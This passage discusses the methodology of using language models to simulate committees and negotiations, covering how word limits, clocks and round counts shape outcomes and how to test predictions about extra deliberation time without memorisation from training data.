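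Suppose the chair makes all the proposals and the board votes after every four rounds of discussion. The board holds two votes if speeches are short and one if they are long. In the earlier model, one vote leads to release and two votes lead to written consent. The simulated members could therefore adopt a different rule about relatives if the researcher's instructions led them to give longer speeches.

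This assumes that the members know how many votes are left and look ahead. If they aren't told about the word limit, they may behave as though the discussion will continue. In the model, members who expect to keep voting indefinitely refuse both changes, so relatives get no access even though the program stops after one or two votes. Researchers comparing different limits should therefore also vary what the members know about them.

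The program's limit can also cause trouble if it is confused with the committee's deadline. A simulated board that uses up its 12,000 words at an imagined 17:20 on Friday still has time left before its deadline. If the program records this as a failure to agree and applies last year's instructions, the word limit has determined the outcome of the man's request. It would be more accurate to report that the simulation didn't finish. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019), an earlier protocol for automated voters, makes both the limit and the default explicit, and simulations of committees should do the same.

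### Clocks and extra rounds

A language model also can't track a deadline in minutes unless the program supplies the time. Two simulated negotiators told at the start that they have three minutes might write leisurely counteroffers with ten seconds left. A limit of six turns should be easier to follow, since they can count the turns in the transcript. If they fail to agree within three minutes but succeed within six turns, they may have lost track of the time, and the failure would then be little evidence of how two people would bargain under pressure.

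The effect of a time limit also depends on the computer's speed. In a three-minute negotiation, a machine that generates a speech in ten seconds has time for 18 speeches, while one that takes 30 seconds has time for six. Under the same deadline, the simulated pair on the faster machine can exchange more speeches to work through its disagreement. To imitate the Bilkent students, a researcher would have to match roughly how much two people can say in the time allowed, by slowing the program down or limiting its speeches.

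More rounds of deliberation won't necessarily make a simulated committee more accurate. One member might point out a mistake that the others then correct, but the others might also start repeating a confident member's mistake. When one model generates all seven members, their views come from the same training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who reached their views separately. A program that stops as soon as all seven agree could end the discussion before any member has checked an assumption they all share.

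A researcher can test how much the number of rounds matters by running the simulation many times with different limits. Suppose 58 of 100 simulated boards choose written consent after four rounds, but only 31 of 100 do after eight. The assistant shouldn't report written consent as the board's view just because the program's default is four rounds. If the figures were 58 and 57, the choice of limit would be less of a concern, though both sets of simulations might still be wrong about the real members in the same way.

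### Testing an imagined extension

A simulation could reproduce a committee's actual vote and still be bad at predicting what the members would have done with another month. The researcher may have adjusted the simulated members until their votes matched the real ones. To test predictions about extra time, the researcher would need a real committee that stopped, later returned to the question and reached a result. The researcher would give the simulation only what the members knew when they stopped.

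The pandemic agreement looks like a suitable test, because negotiators left a marked-up draft in May 2024 and finished a year later. But a language model trained after that may have read the final agreement and could "predict" it from memory. A simulation that kept the United States in the talks might also be right about how the original states would have continued and still get the actual wording wrong.

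The simulation would also have to beat a simple guess, such as wording that falls between the two sides' proposals. If a simulation with dozens of delegates and a hundred rounds did no better, its long discussion would have added little.

A researcher could avoid the memory problem by simulating the talks on the agreement's unfinished annex before the next round in January, recording the predictions, and comparing them with whatever states eventually adopt. The researcher should also fix the number of simulated rounds in advance, since trying ten different lengths and publishing the most successful one would show little about which length to use next time. Even then, this would test only one committee, and tests on several more might be needed before an assistant had good reason to trust a simulated extra month.
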